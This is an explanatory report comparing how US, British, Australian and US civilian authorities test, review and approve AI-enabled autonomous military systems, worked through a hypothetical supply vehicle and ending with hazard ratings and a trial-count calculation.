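Suppose the contractor replaces the supply vehicle's hand-written planner with one trained by reinforcement learning. The detector would still fall within the manual's scope because it learned from labeled images, but the new planner would not. The scope paragraphs contain no rule for a vehicle that has both. A cautious test team would apply the manual to the complete vehicle and agree on separate methods for the planner. A contractor under schedule pressure could argue that the manual no longer governs the vehicle's driving decisions.

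The boundary is also unclear for detectors. Engineers often start with a large model that has learned general patterns from unlabeled images, then train it further on labeled ones. The further training is supervised learning, but the earlier training might count as an advanced type of AI, and a fault could come from either.

Removing the exclusion alone would not solve the problem. Testers can compare each of a detector's outputs with a label, but a planner's decision to turn left changes what the cameras capture next, so testers have no fixed list of right answers and have to judge whole journeys. If a language model turned a commander's written order into a route, testers would also have to try many wordings of the same order, and the model might respond differently to the same wording on different days.

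The widest gap is for unarmed systems bought outside the major programs. Suppose the army bought a supply vehicle through the middle tier, with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Directive 3000.09 and the statutory limits on production would not cover the vehicle, and the manual would not cover its planner. The department's general instructions on testing would still apply, as would any safety approvals the army required. But the vehicle would receive less outside scrutiny than seems warranted for a heavy machine that drives among soldiers and could injure them.

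The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, required the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standardized test methods for AI in national security by October 3. White House officials were to review the methods before any publication. The order covers more than supervised learning, so any resulting methods could fill part of the gap, but some may remain classified.

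### The review before fielding, and the waiver

An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval for development needs it again before troops use it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

Before fielding a weapon, officials require demonstrations that its capabilities and interface, together with the operators' training and tactics, allow people to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Tests must assess performance in realistic conditions, including under enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon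 fast enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in use.

The program also needs monitoring to catch changes in the environment, the input data or the way people use the weapon that could lead to failures. Lawyers must have completed their review. The second list has no separate entries for limits on the time and area of an attack or for risks to non-targets, both of which the first review covers. The directive's general policy still requires testing to provide confidence that attacks stay within their limits, so a program would be unwise to leave out that evidence.

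Prototype weapons still have to go through the review before they are fielded. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the acquisition approach, and explicitly includes middle tier programs and prototyping efforts. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. For example, a program would need approval before an army unit took ten prototype armed vehicles on a real patrol.

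A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not specify how large the difference must be. Retraining the armed vehicle's detector to recognize the same vehicles in snow might fit the original approval if the reviewers had approved winter use. Training it to recognize pickup trucks as well would add a new kind of target.

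In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The waiver covers the reviews and their criteria. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, although an urgent need will leave little time for either. The directive does not define urgent military need or set an expiry date for a waiver.

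### The version in force and the public record

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still appears to govern programs in December 2026, but its replacement is overdue. The White House memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, though the department could have issued one without releasing it.

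The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle since its introduction in 2012. Development can take several years, so a program could pass its first review under one version of the directive and face different criteria at its second. Keeping the raw test data would be sensible, since a pass against an old criterion may be of little use later.

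The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The supply vehicle's contractor could not, for example, send a retrained detector to vehicles in the field without first telling the army and getting its approval.

Little is public about the weapons that have gone through senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct denial from the department.

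The silence could mean that the exemptions cover nearly everything US forces field, or that the department has completed reviews in secret. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge how demanding the reviews are in practice. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

### What Congress has added and proposed

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to the congressional defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to notify the committees when the deputy secretary waives a review under Directive 3000.09. This requirement does not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

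The 2026 act also orders the department to set up a cross-functional team to assess the AI models it uses. The team's tasks include developing a common assessment framework, due in June 2027. The provision is not limited to supervised learning, so the framework could help with models that Manual 5000.101 excludes. However, a good result for a model would not establish that a weapon containing it is fit to field.

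In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a much fuller set of rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. Only Congress could then change or repeal the statute, whereas the secretary can rewrite a directive, as the June memorandum requires.

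The draft also requires that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its action. Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and the system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data. The existing directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, but the Senate wording is more specific about taking control.

Testers could check such functions by ordering the armed vehicle to attack a dummy target, telling an operator to stop it, and measuring the delay. They would also need to jam the radio link, because a manual control that depends on radio is useless when the signal fails. The directive accepts a different safe response, ending the engagement, when a weapon cannot stay within its limits. It is unclear whether that alone would satisfy a requirement for manual control.

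The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic that a system used to select its targets. The directive calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but does not specify such a record. After a system fires on the wrong target, investigators would want the camera images, the detector's outputs, the software version and the operator's commands. A contractor has to design storage for all this into the vehicle. The logic is harder to preserve, because saving a neural network's parameters does not show why it classified a tractor as a tank.

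The draft specifies criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. It would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimize failures. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would also create a shared repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The directive requires monitoring after fielding but has no such repository. If one program found that its detector failed in smoke, another program could learn this from the repository before its own field trials.

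The negotiated text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8, 2026. At that point it was an unnumbered bill that still needed votes in both chambers and then the president's signature. The next day, The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) described it as the compromise bill.

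The bill's first title covers procurement, and its second covers research and testing. Their section headings include standards for networked, autonomous weapons that counter small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, an alternative test pathway, and the deputy directors of operational testing. None of the headings mentions human judgment, intervention and fail-safe functions, target-selection records, or an incident repository. One section concerns a "test and evaluation repository", but its heading places it under the Test Resource Management Center and does not mention accidents or near misses.

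Negotiators may still have kept the Senate rules in later titles of the new bill, since Congress put the 2026 act's provisions on waivers and AI models in that act's later titles, but this is unconfirmed. Until a bill with such rules becomes law, program managers have to meet the directive's requirements, though they would be prudent to design in a log and a tested means of intervention now.

Some of these decisions may also move from the individual services to a new command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for the command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Its planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and were due to discuss acquisition authorities with Congress by the end of December 2026. According to their memo, the secretary can delegate existing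 authorities to the command if Congress does not act.

### Whether "appropriate" judgment is testable

Both senior reviews center on "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that the Arms Control Association describes as lacking a clear definition. A test team can measure whether the supply vehicle stops within a certain distance, but it cannot verify an "appropriate level" of judgment until someone states what operators must know, what they must be able to do and how quickly.

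It can also be unclear whether a weapon needs review at all. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The attack began as semi-autonomous because the formation was a specific target group. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected, and whether the commander's original decision covers the tank they find.

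The argument for a flexible standard is that weapons and the conditions they are used in vary. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations said the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the environment. Just Security adds other factors, including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles. If operators had to approve every shot, the defense could fail, so they exercise judgment earlier, when they decide to switch the system on and what it may fire at. An operator attacking a parked truck may have several minutes, so a rule loose enough for the ship would demand too little of that operator.

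This is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons, but each weapon still needs a precise rule that its program could fail to meet. For the armed vehicle, reviewers could require that, in a stated share of trials held at night and with a delayed video link, trained soldiers recognize a wrongly selected target and stop the attack before the gun fires. For the ship's defenses, they could test whether the crew understand, before activating the system, which aircraft it might attack.

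The directive allows such criteria, and its requirements on interfaces, training and limits to an attack provide a starting point. But it does not require the program to publish the criteria, and the department won't discuss individual reviews, so critics cannot check whether "appropriate" sets a demanding standard in practice. The Senate committee's draft keeps the phrase and adds "ultimate human responsibility", which is no easier to measure. The draft's requirements for intervention, monitoring and records would help testers more.

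The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Published criteria for each class of weapon would give suppliers, lawmakers and testers something more specific to debate, though the Pentagon might need to keep exact performance figures secret from an enemy.

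### Approvals, evidence and decision-makers

The order below is typical for a major weapon program. Programs on faster pathways may combine some steps, and the waiver can come before either senior review.

| Approval | Where it applies | Main evidence | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from senior review | Weapons in the four exempt groups | Written record of the intended use and why it qualifies | Military service or other buying organization, with advice from the working group on request |
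| Senior review before formal development | Other autonomous weapons | Design, safety measures, test plans, preliminary legal review | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Waiver of senior review | Urgent military need | Request explaining the need; notice to Congress under the 2026 act | Deputy secretary of defense |
| Developmental test strategy | Top category of program under oversight | Planned tests and the decisions they support | Under secretary for research and engineering |
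| Operational and live fire test plans | Major programs and others under the operational test office's oversight | Realistic scenarios, users, measures and resources | Director of the operational test office |
| Departure from Manual 5000.101 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems on that office's oversight list | Reasons for the departure and the proposed alternative | Director of the operational test office |
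| Production beyond the low initial rate | Major defense acquisition programs | Completed operational tests, live fire tests where required, and the director's report | Milestone decision authority |
| Senior review before fielding | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Test results, trained operators, monitoring arrangements, completed legal review | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
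| Ordinary fielding approval | All systems, including unarmed and exempt ones | Test results and safety approvals for the intended use | Official responsible for the program under its pathway |

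## What the United Kingdom, Australia and US civilian agencies require

If the British Army bought the supply vehicle, the contractor would normally have to argue in writing that it is safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and a named official would have to accept the remaining risk. Passing tests would not be enough to get the vehicle into service. Australia also relies on named officials but has published much less about the evidence they need. US civilian agencies have their own rules for AI whose output could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

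### Accountability and approval in British defense

The main British rulebook is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. It covers AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defense need, from early research to disposal. Unlike the US test manual, it includes reinforcement learning and large language models. A supply vehicle whose planner learned by trial and error would fall under the same rules as one with only a trained detector.

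Every major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence, such as the army or the agency that buys equipment, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. The organization's board must also send a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that the senior officers do not test or certify systems themselves. When the buying agency hands over the supply vehicle, its officer must confirm that the army has people in place who are accountable for it, and the army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

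The seniority of the approver depends on the project's ethical risk, which in JSP 936 includes physical injury as well as harms such as discrimination. The project team rates each risk by its likelihood and impact together. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defense-wide body such as the committee that approves investments, and the organization itself can handle moderate and minor risks.

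The rating reflects the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. Ministers therefore don't have to review every machine that could kill someone, but the choice of approver depends on the team's own assumptions. For example, the team might rate the supply vehicle "moderate" because a speed limit and a backup sensor should prevent most collisions. If the sensor cannot detect people in long grass, the rating is too low, and the project never reaches the senior people who might have questioned it.

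Under JSP 936, AI that applies physical force, or is novel or contentious, gets special attention, and the riskiest projects must go to the ministry's AI policy unit. But the policy has no equivalent of the two fixed senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, so the armed version of the vehicle would not automatically go to ministers. The ministry has not released Part 2, which contains the guidance on assessing risk, so outsiders cannot tell what separates a moderate risk from a major one.

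### Evidence at each stage

JSP 936 lets teams choose their development process, but sets requirements that apply whichever process they choose. The table lists the main requirements, with examples for the supply vehicle.

| Stage | What the team must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Legal advice and an ethical risk assessment | Who could get hurt, including civilians near the route |
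| Requirements | A hazard analysis that covers faults in the data; a clear description of the operating envelope | The terrain, light and weather in which the detector has to find people |
| Data | Separate sets for training, the developers' own tests and independent verification; a record of the data's origin | Images of people lying down, held by a separate team |
| Model | Assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | A warning that detection gets worse at dusk |
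| Verification and validation | Results across the operating envelope, including its edges; safe behavior outside it | What the vehicle does when fog hides the track |
| Integration | Analysis of differences between the test setup and the final system | The effect of a slower onboard computer |
| Use | Monitoring of performance and surroundings | Checks with dummies when the seasons change |
| Update | Tests of both existing and new behavior | Summer results after retraining on winter images |

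A learned component causes the most trouble at the requirements stage, because nobody can trace a requirement to a rule inside the detector. The UK Ministry of Defence instead requires the team to show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement, which is to find people in time to stop. Because this evidence is weaker, the ministry also wants teams on riskier projects to record why they chose AI over existing technology. If the uncertainty is too great, the team must not use AI.

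Where AI replaces a person, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The natural comparison for the supply vehicle is with soldiers driving trucks, but comparing average risk can miss a change in who gets hurt. A vehicle that never gets tired may hit fewer people overall but more people lying in grass, whom a human driver would expect to find near a camp.

According to the ministry's cover note, JSP 936 is in many ways something to aim for, because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet comply are supposed to understand the resulting risk and plan how to reach compliance.

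### The safety case and the legal review

JSP 936 builds on a contractor's older duty to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case that deals with risk to life. That duty comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056. The hazards that a team identifies under JSP 936 feed into the safety case. The standard applies through the contract, and the ministry can remove clauses that don't suit a particular purchase.

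The contractor makes the argument, but only an accountable person, normally a ministry official, can judge that the risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Getting risks that low requires good practice and can also mean adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a heat-sensing camera might help the supply vehicle find people in grass. Even if the vehicle already met its required detection rate, the contractor might have to explain why it left the camera out. The unit that operates the vehicle may need a separate safety case if, say, it wants to drive at night and the original case assumed daylight.

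People who write a safety argument tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the standard requires engineering work that can find counter-evidence. It also requires varied evidence, so that one mistaken result does not undermine the whole case. The standard warns that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design. If the supply vehicle suddenly leaves the track, the contractor must find out whether the planner was avoiding a hole or doing something unsafe. The contractor's own safety auditor must be independent of the teams they audit. The ministry can also appoint an outside auditor, but the standard cannot require this because it binds only contractors.

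The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, gives more specific technical advice. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early projects freeze the trained model before integration and consider conventionally built run-time monitors. The authority does not consider testing a substitute for careful development. For the supply vehicle, the same advice would discourage a detector that keeps learning on the road and favor a simple radar that triggers the brakes whenever something solid is close ahead.

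A safety case does not establish whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Australia, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. JSP 936 requires legal advice from the start of an AI project. Teams must also analyze which tasks people will do and which the machine will do, partly to provide evidence for safety cases and legal reviews. The unarmed supply vehicle would probably not need a weapons review. For the armed version, lawyers and safety engineers would want some of the same test results, such as how often the detector mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

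### British practice so far

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Seventeen organizations had nominated senior officers, whose statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. Organizations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry was still turning its general policy into guidance for particular uses. The ministry concluded that its governance matched its level of AI activity, but this is hard to check because the self-assessment gave no results for individual systems. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines the directive's requirements. According to a summary by Pulse Augur, the paper highlights practical difficulties in applying the policy and a need to develop assurance methods further.

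The ministry is trying to buy faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment have had a three-month fast-track process since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months leaves little time to negotiate access to the training images, or even delivery of the safety case, which a contractor may be able to withhold unless the contract says otherwise.

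The safety rules may change too. In February 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* asked industry for examples of rules that add unreasonable time or cost. Defense minister Luke Pollard mentioned the review in a parliamentary answer on July 8, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. The ministry also expects "sandbox" measures in a bill then before Parliament to make testing easier. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, but no revised version appears to have been published.

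### Australia

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI from research to decommissioning. At each stage, an identifiable official called the accountable officer answers for the system. Before the supply vehicle passes from the buyers to the army, the outgoing officer must document its risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the incoming officer. For AI in a weapon, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and at which stages an Article 36 review is necessary.

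In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia has described its approach as a "system of control", in which people set limits at many points in a weapon's life instead of relying on one final check. The 2026 policy follows the same idea without using that phrase. It requires layers of policies, processes, training and procedures at every stage, in proportion to the risk. These include testing and post-incident reviews. The accountable officer also chooses a control model, which describes how people supervise the machine or work with it. For the supply vehicle, the layers might include tests of the detector, a course for soldiers, a ban on driving near field hospitals and an inquiry after any collision.

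Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the speed limit, the soldiers' course and the driving rules all rely on the same wrong figure for detection at dusk, they will fail together.

The policy contains no risk scale, approval levels or list of required test results. As of late 2026, the department does not appear to have published a separate procedure for approving autonomous systems. Contractors can therefore find out what kind of official will decide, but not what evidence that official will accept.

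Australian critics disagree about what is wrong with the defense department's approach to AI and autonomous systems. Before the department's AI policy appeared, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Aligning for advantage* (2025) urged it to identify gaps in its approach to autonomous systems and update policy to make better use of those systems. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* calls for points at which AI-assisted decision tools defer to human review. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) warns that the policy will keep out useful electronic warfare systems. There appears to be no public audit of the policy yet.

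### US civilian agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memoranda to federal agencies. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers the use of AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. They kept the basic method of the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which also included risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

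Under the definition quoted in the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with "a legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". If the Forest Service bought the supply vehicle to carry equipment to firefighters, the detector would count as high-impact because the vehicle relies on it to avoid hitting people.

Before using the vehicle, the agency would have to test it in ways that reflect expected real-world use and plan how to reduce the risks. It would also have to complete an impact assessment covering the vehicle's purpose and benefits, data quality, costs and possible harms. The assessment would include an independent review within the agency and a signed acceptance of the risk. Once the vehicle was in use, the agency would have to monitor it and train its operators.

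An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular use. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. An agency that wants to buy a vehicle can therefore exempt itself from the requirement to test it.

M-25-22 extends the approach to contracts by requiring agencies to secure terms that let them test and monitor what they buy, protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

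Neither memorandum applies to AI in national security systems. By law, these include systems critical to military missions and equipment integral to a weapon, but not routine business applications such as logistics. The memoranda probably wouldn't cover an army vehicle that resupplies troops in the field, but they might cover one that moves boxes between warehouses.

OMB added a memorandum on buying language models in December 2025, but it has little relevance to a vehicle's detector. The April memoranda appear to remain in force, though this is unconfirmed. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the high-impact practices in place, so there is little evidence yet of how well those practices work.

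### Arguing for safety and passing tests

British and US defense programs both involve testing and safety approval. Britain organizes the evidence mainly around a safety argument, while US defense programs organize it mainly around a sequence of prescribed tests and reviews.

| Authority | Main basis for approval | Likely to catch in the supply vehicle | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defense | Safety case and JSP 936 evidence | Test results that do not support the claims made from them | A hazard that nobody thought of |
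| US defense | Prescribed tests and reviews | Faults that appear when soldiers use the vehicle realistically | Rare faults; faults in small programs with little outside scrutiny |
| Australian defense | Layered controls under an accountable officer | Unclear responsibility after a handover | Thin test evidence, because no published minimum exists |
| US civilian agencies | Tests and an impact assessment before high-impact use | Use without any study of possible harm | Faults that a waiver leaves untested |

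Suppose the detector finds people who are standing but often misses people lying in long grass. A British contractor that has identified this hazard must produce evidence about it or limit the vehicle's use. A reviewer can ask why trials on a mown range support a claim about detection in long grass. In a US program whose specification mentions only standing dummies, the vehicle could pass its range tests without anyone raising that question.

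But if nobody on the British project thinks of people lying down, the safety case may be persuasive yet wrong. US operational testing is more likely to expose the mistake, because soldiers on a realistic exercise will lie down even if no engineer thought to test for it.

Operational testing is weaker at finding rare faults. If the detector misses one person in every 1,000 and an exercise includes 200 independent encounters, the testers have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no misses. A safety case can include further protection, such as the radar, provided that the grass does not hide people from both sensors.

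A good safety case is also weak evidence that the vehicle is useful. Defence Standard 00-056 covers effectiveness and reliability only where they create a risk to life, so a vehicle that stops for every bush could meet the standard. British teams have to rely on the validation required by JSP 936 to catch that problem, whereas US operational testers look for it directly.

The US approach also depends on programs finding the right guidance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a scenario in which a program buys targeting AI through the software pathway. It finds that the rules explicitly cover AI testing once CDAO's supplementary guidance is included, but that the pathway's core testing guidance lacks some of the AI-specific material a program needs. A team that followed only the core guidance could plan too few tests of the detector.

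## Planning the tests: hazards, requirements, trial numbers and contracts

The number of tests the supply vehicle needs depends on decisions the program office makes long before the vehicle reaches a test range. The office has to work out who could get hurt and how, then turn each danger into a requirement that a test can show the vehicle meets or fails. It needs those requirements to calculate the number of trials and to write a contract that gives testers what they need to run them.

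### Rating the hazards

US programs rate hazards by the method in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a safety standard that covers hardware and software from design to disposal. A 2024 conference presentation by DeLuca and Vega, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group was to recommend whether to revise the standard as MIL-STD-882F or replace some or all of it with non-government standards.

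No successor to MIL-STD-882E appears to have come out by December 2026. The GlobalSpec catalog entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amendment from September 2023 as the current version. That amendment was part of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated May 1, still refers to 882E. The categories below come from the 2012 text, so a program should check them against the amended version.

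Under the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that kills or injures someone or damages property or the environment. For the supply vehicle, the obvious hazard is a person in its path whom the detector misses. The Department of Defense suggests finding less obvious hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts examine how each command in a system could do harm. The stop command, for example, could come too late or not at all. It could end too soon if the detector loses sight of someone who has sat down. It could also come when nobody is there, which is dangerous if a truck is following closely. This could happen even if every part of the vehicle meets its specification, since the specification will allow some false alarms.

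The team then rates each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how often it is likely to happen. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause an injury that costs at least a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000. Negligible covers anything less. Together, the two ratings give a risk level:

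| Probability over the life of one vehicle | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
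| Improbable: generally less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A heavy vehicle can kill the person it hits, so the supply vehicle's collision hazard is catastrophic. The hazard can be rated no better than Medium unless the designers eliminate it or make a collision survivable.

The standard ranks the ways to reduce a risk, starting with a design that removes the hazard. Design changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe, such as a lower top speed, come second. Engineered safeguards, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, are third, and warning devices, such as a horn, are fourth. Signs, procedures (such as telling soldiers to keep off the track), training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard.

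Someone has to accept any remaining risk. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, the program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a program executive officer, and high risks go to the acquisition executive of the military service or the whole department. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Portfolio acquisition executives have since begun to replace program executive offices, so a program should get written confirmation of who now accepts serious risks.

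Risk acceptance has to come before the program exposes anyone to a known hazard, including test participants. A range trial with a soldier walking near the vehicle needs its own risk acceptance, perhaps years before fielding. The assessment for that trial covers a specified configuration of hardware and software, so if the contractor installs a retrained detector the night before, the acceptance no longer covers the vehicle.

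### How much control the software has

The probability ratings are hard to apply to software. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E states that historical data cannot supply a failure probability for a single software function, because most software is specific to one application. Safety analysts therefore typically assume that the software always fails, according to slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association. Analysts who assume this of the detector can quickly see what else would protect a person in the vehicle's path.

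The standard instead combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over the machine. The result is a required level of rigor, meaning the amount of analysis and testing. For a catastrophic hazard, the levels are as follows:

| Control category | What it could mean for the supply vehicle | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software drives and brakes, and nothing else can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
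| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard, such as a radar brake, has time to act | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
| 4. Influential | Software informs an operator, who can avoid a mishap without acting on it | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
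| 5. No safety impact | Software counts the crates on board | None |

"Semi-autonomous" means something different here than in Directive 3000.09, where the term concerns who selects a weapon's targets. A single radar brake would make the supply vehicle safer but would not reduce the analysis its software needs.

Code analysis is a poor fit for the detector because reviewers can read the code that loads camera images and runs the network, but not the network's trained parameters. The standard lists no separate tasks for those parameters. If a program omits or doesn't finish a required task, it must record the software's contribution to risk at a set level, which is High for the most critical software. The program manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

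If the standard is read strictly, the code analysis of a detector is never complete, so every such vehicle would go to the service's top acquisition official. A lenient reading would require only a review of the ordinary code around the network, which reveals little about whether the vehicle can find people. A program can avoid this argument by getting early approval for its own version of the categories and tasks, which the standard permits. For the detector, that version could require a code review of the surrounding software, plus a training data review and tests on unseen images for the network. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on carrying out the standard's software tasks.

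### Turning a hazard into a testable requirement

A requirement such as "The vehicle shall be safe around people" is too vague to test. The Department of Defense describes two ways requirements for autonomous behavior go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that must grasp a tool without hitting anything. Engineers with no background in autonomy may try to specify everything. They then write conflicting rules, such as requiring the arm to grasp the tool but never touch an object, or they list objects to avoid and inevitably leave some out. Or they may delete each behavior as untestable until only a broad goal remains, which gives the designer too little to work with.

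For the supply vehicle, a workable requirement is that it fails to stop in fewer than 1% of encounters with a person. That sentence still needs definitions, and it needs an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it applies. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Encounter | A person is in the vehicle's path, or steps into it, at least 20 meters ahead; one approach counts once |
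| Failure | The vehicle touches the person or stops less than two meters away |
| People | Adults standing, walking, crouching or lying down, in uniform or civilian clothes, up to half hidden |
| Terrain | Gravel track, short grass, long grass, woodland track, sand |
| Light and weather | Daylight and dusk, dry or raining, with at least 100 meters of visibility |
| Speed | Up to five meters a second |
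| Outside these conditions | The vehicle stops and alerts its unit |

The 20-meter minimum exists because no vehicle can stop for someone who jumps out just ahead of it. Without an agreed distance, the contractor and the testers would argue over every failure. The requirement in the last row needs its own tests because the vehicle has to recognize fog before it can stop for it.

A contractor can make the 1% easier to meet by narrowing the envelope, so users should agree to every row. If the list omits long grass, the vehicle may pass its tests but be useless to a unit stationed in grassland. Users should also write down their assumptions. The Department of Defense points out that people usually leave many of these unstated because a human operator would infer them. Needs can change after users have agreed on the envelope. The department's example is a vehicle designed for well-marked American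 roads that later has to drive on the left in the United Kingdom, or on unmarked roads.

The requirement also needs a companion that limits needless stops. Otherwise a vehicle that never moves would meet it perfectly.

The 1% limit and the hazard rating use different units, so someone has to check one against the other. If a vehicle has 1,000 encounters during its life and fails in 1% of them, it fails to stop ten times. Even if people jump clear in eight of those cases, it hits someone in the other two. A catastrophic mishap that happens more than once in a vehicle's life is a High risk. To get a better rating, the army could set a stricter limit, keep the vehicle away from places where people walk, or reduce its speed until a collision is unlikely to kill. The rest of the calculation uses 1% because even this modest limit takes a lot of testing to verify.

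### How many trials

Suppose the vehicle fails in a share *p* of encounters. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test team wants a bad vehicle to have little chance of passing. If the team wants confidence *C*, that chance must be no greater than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest number of trials is therefore

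*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

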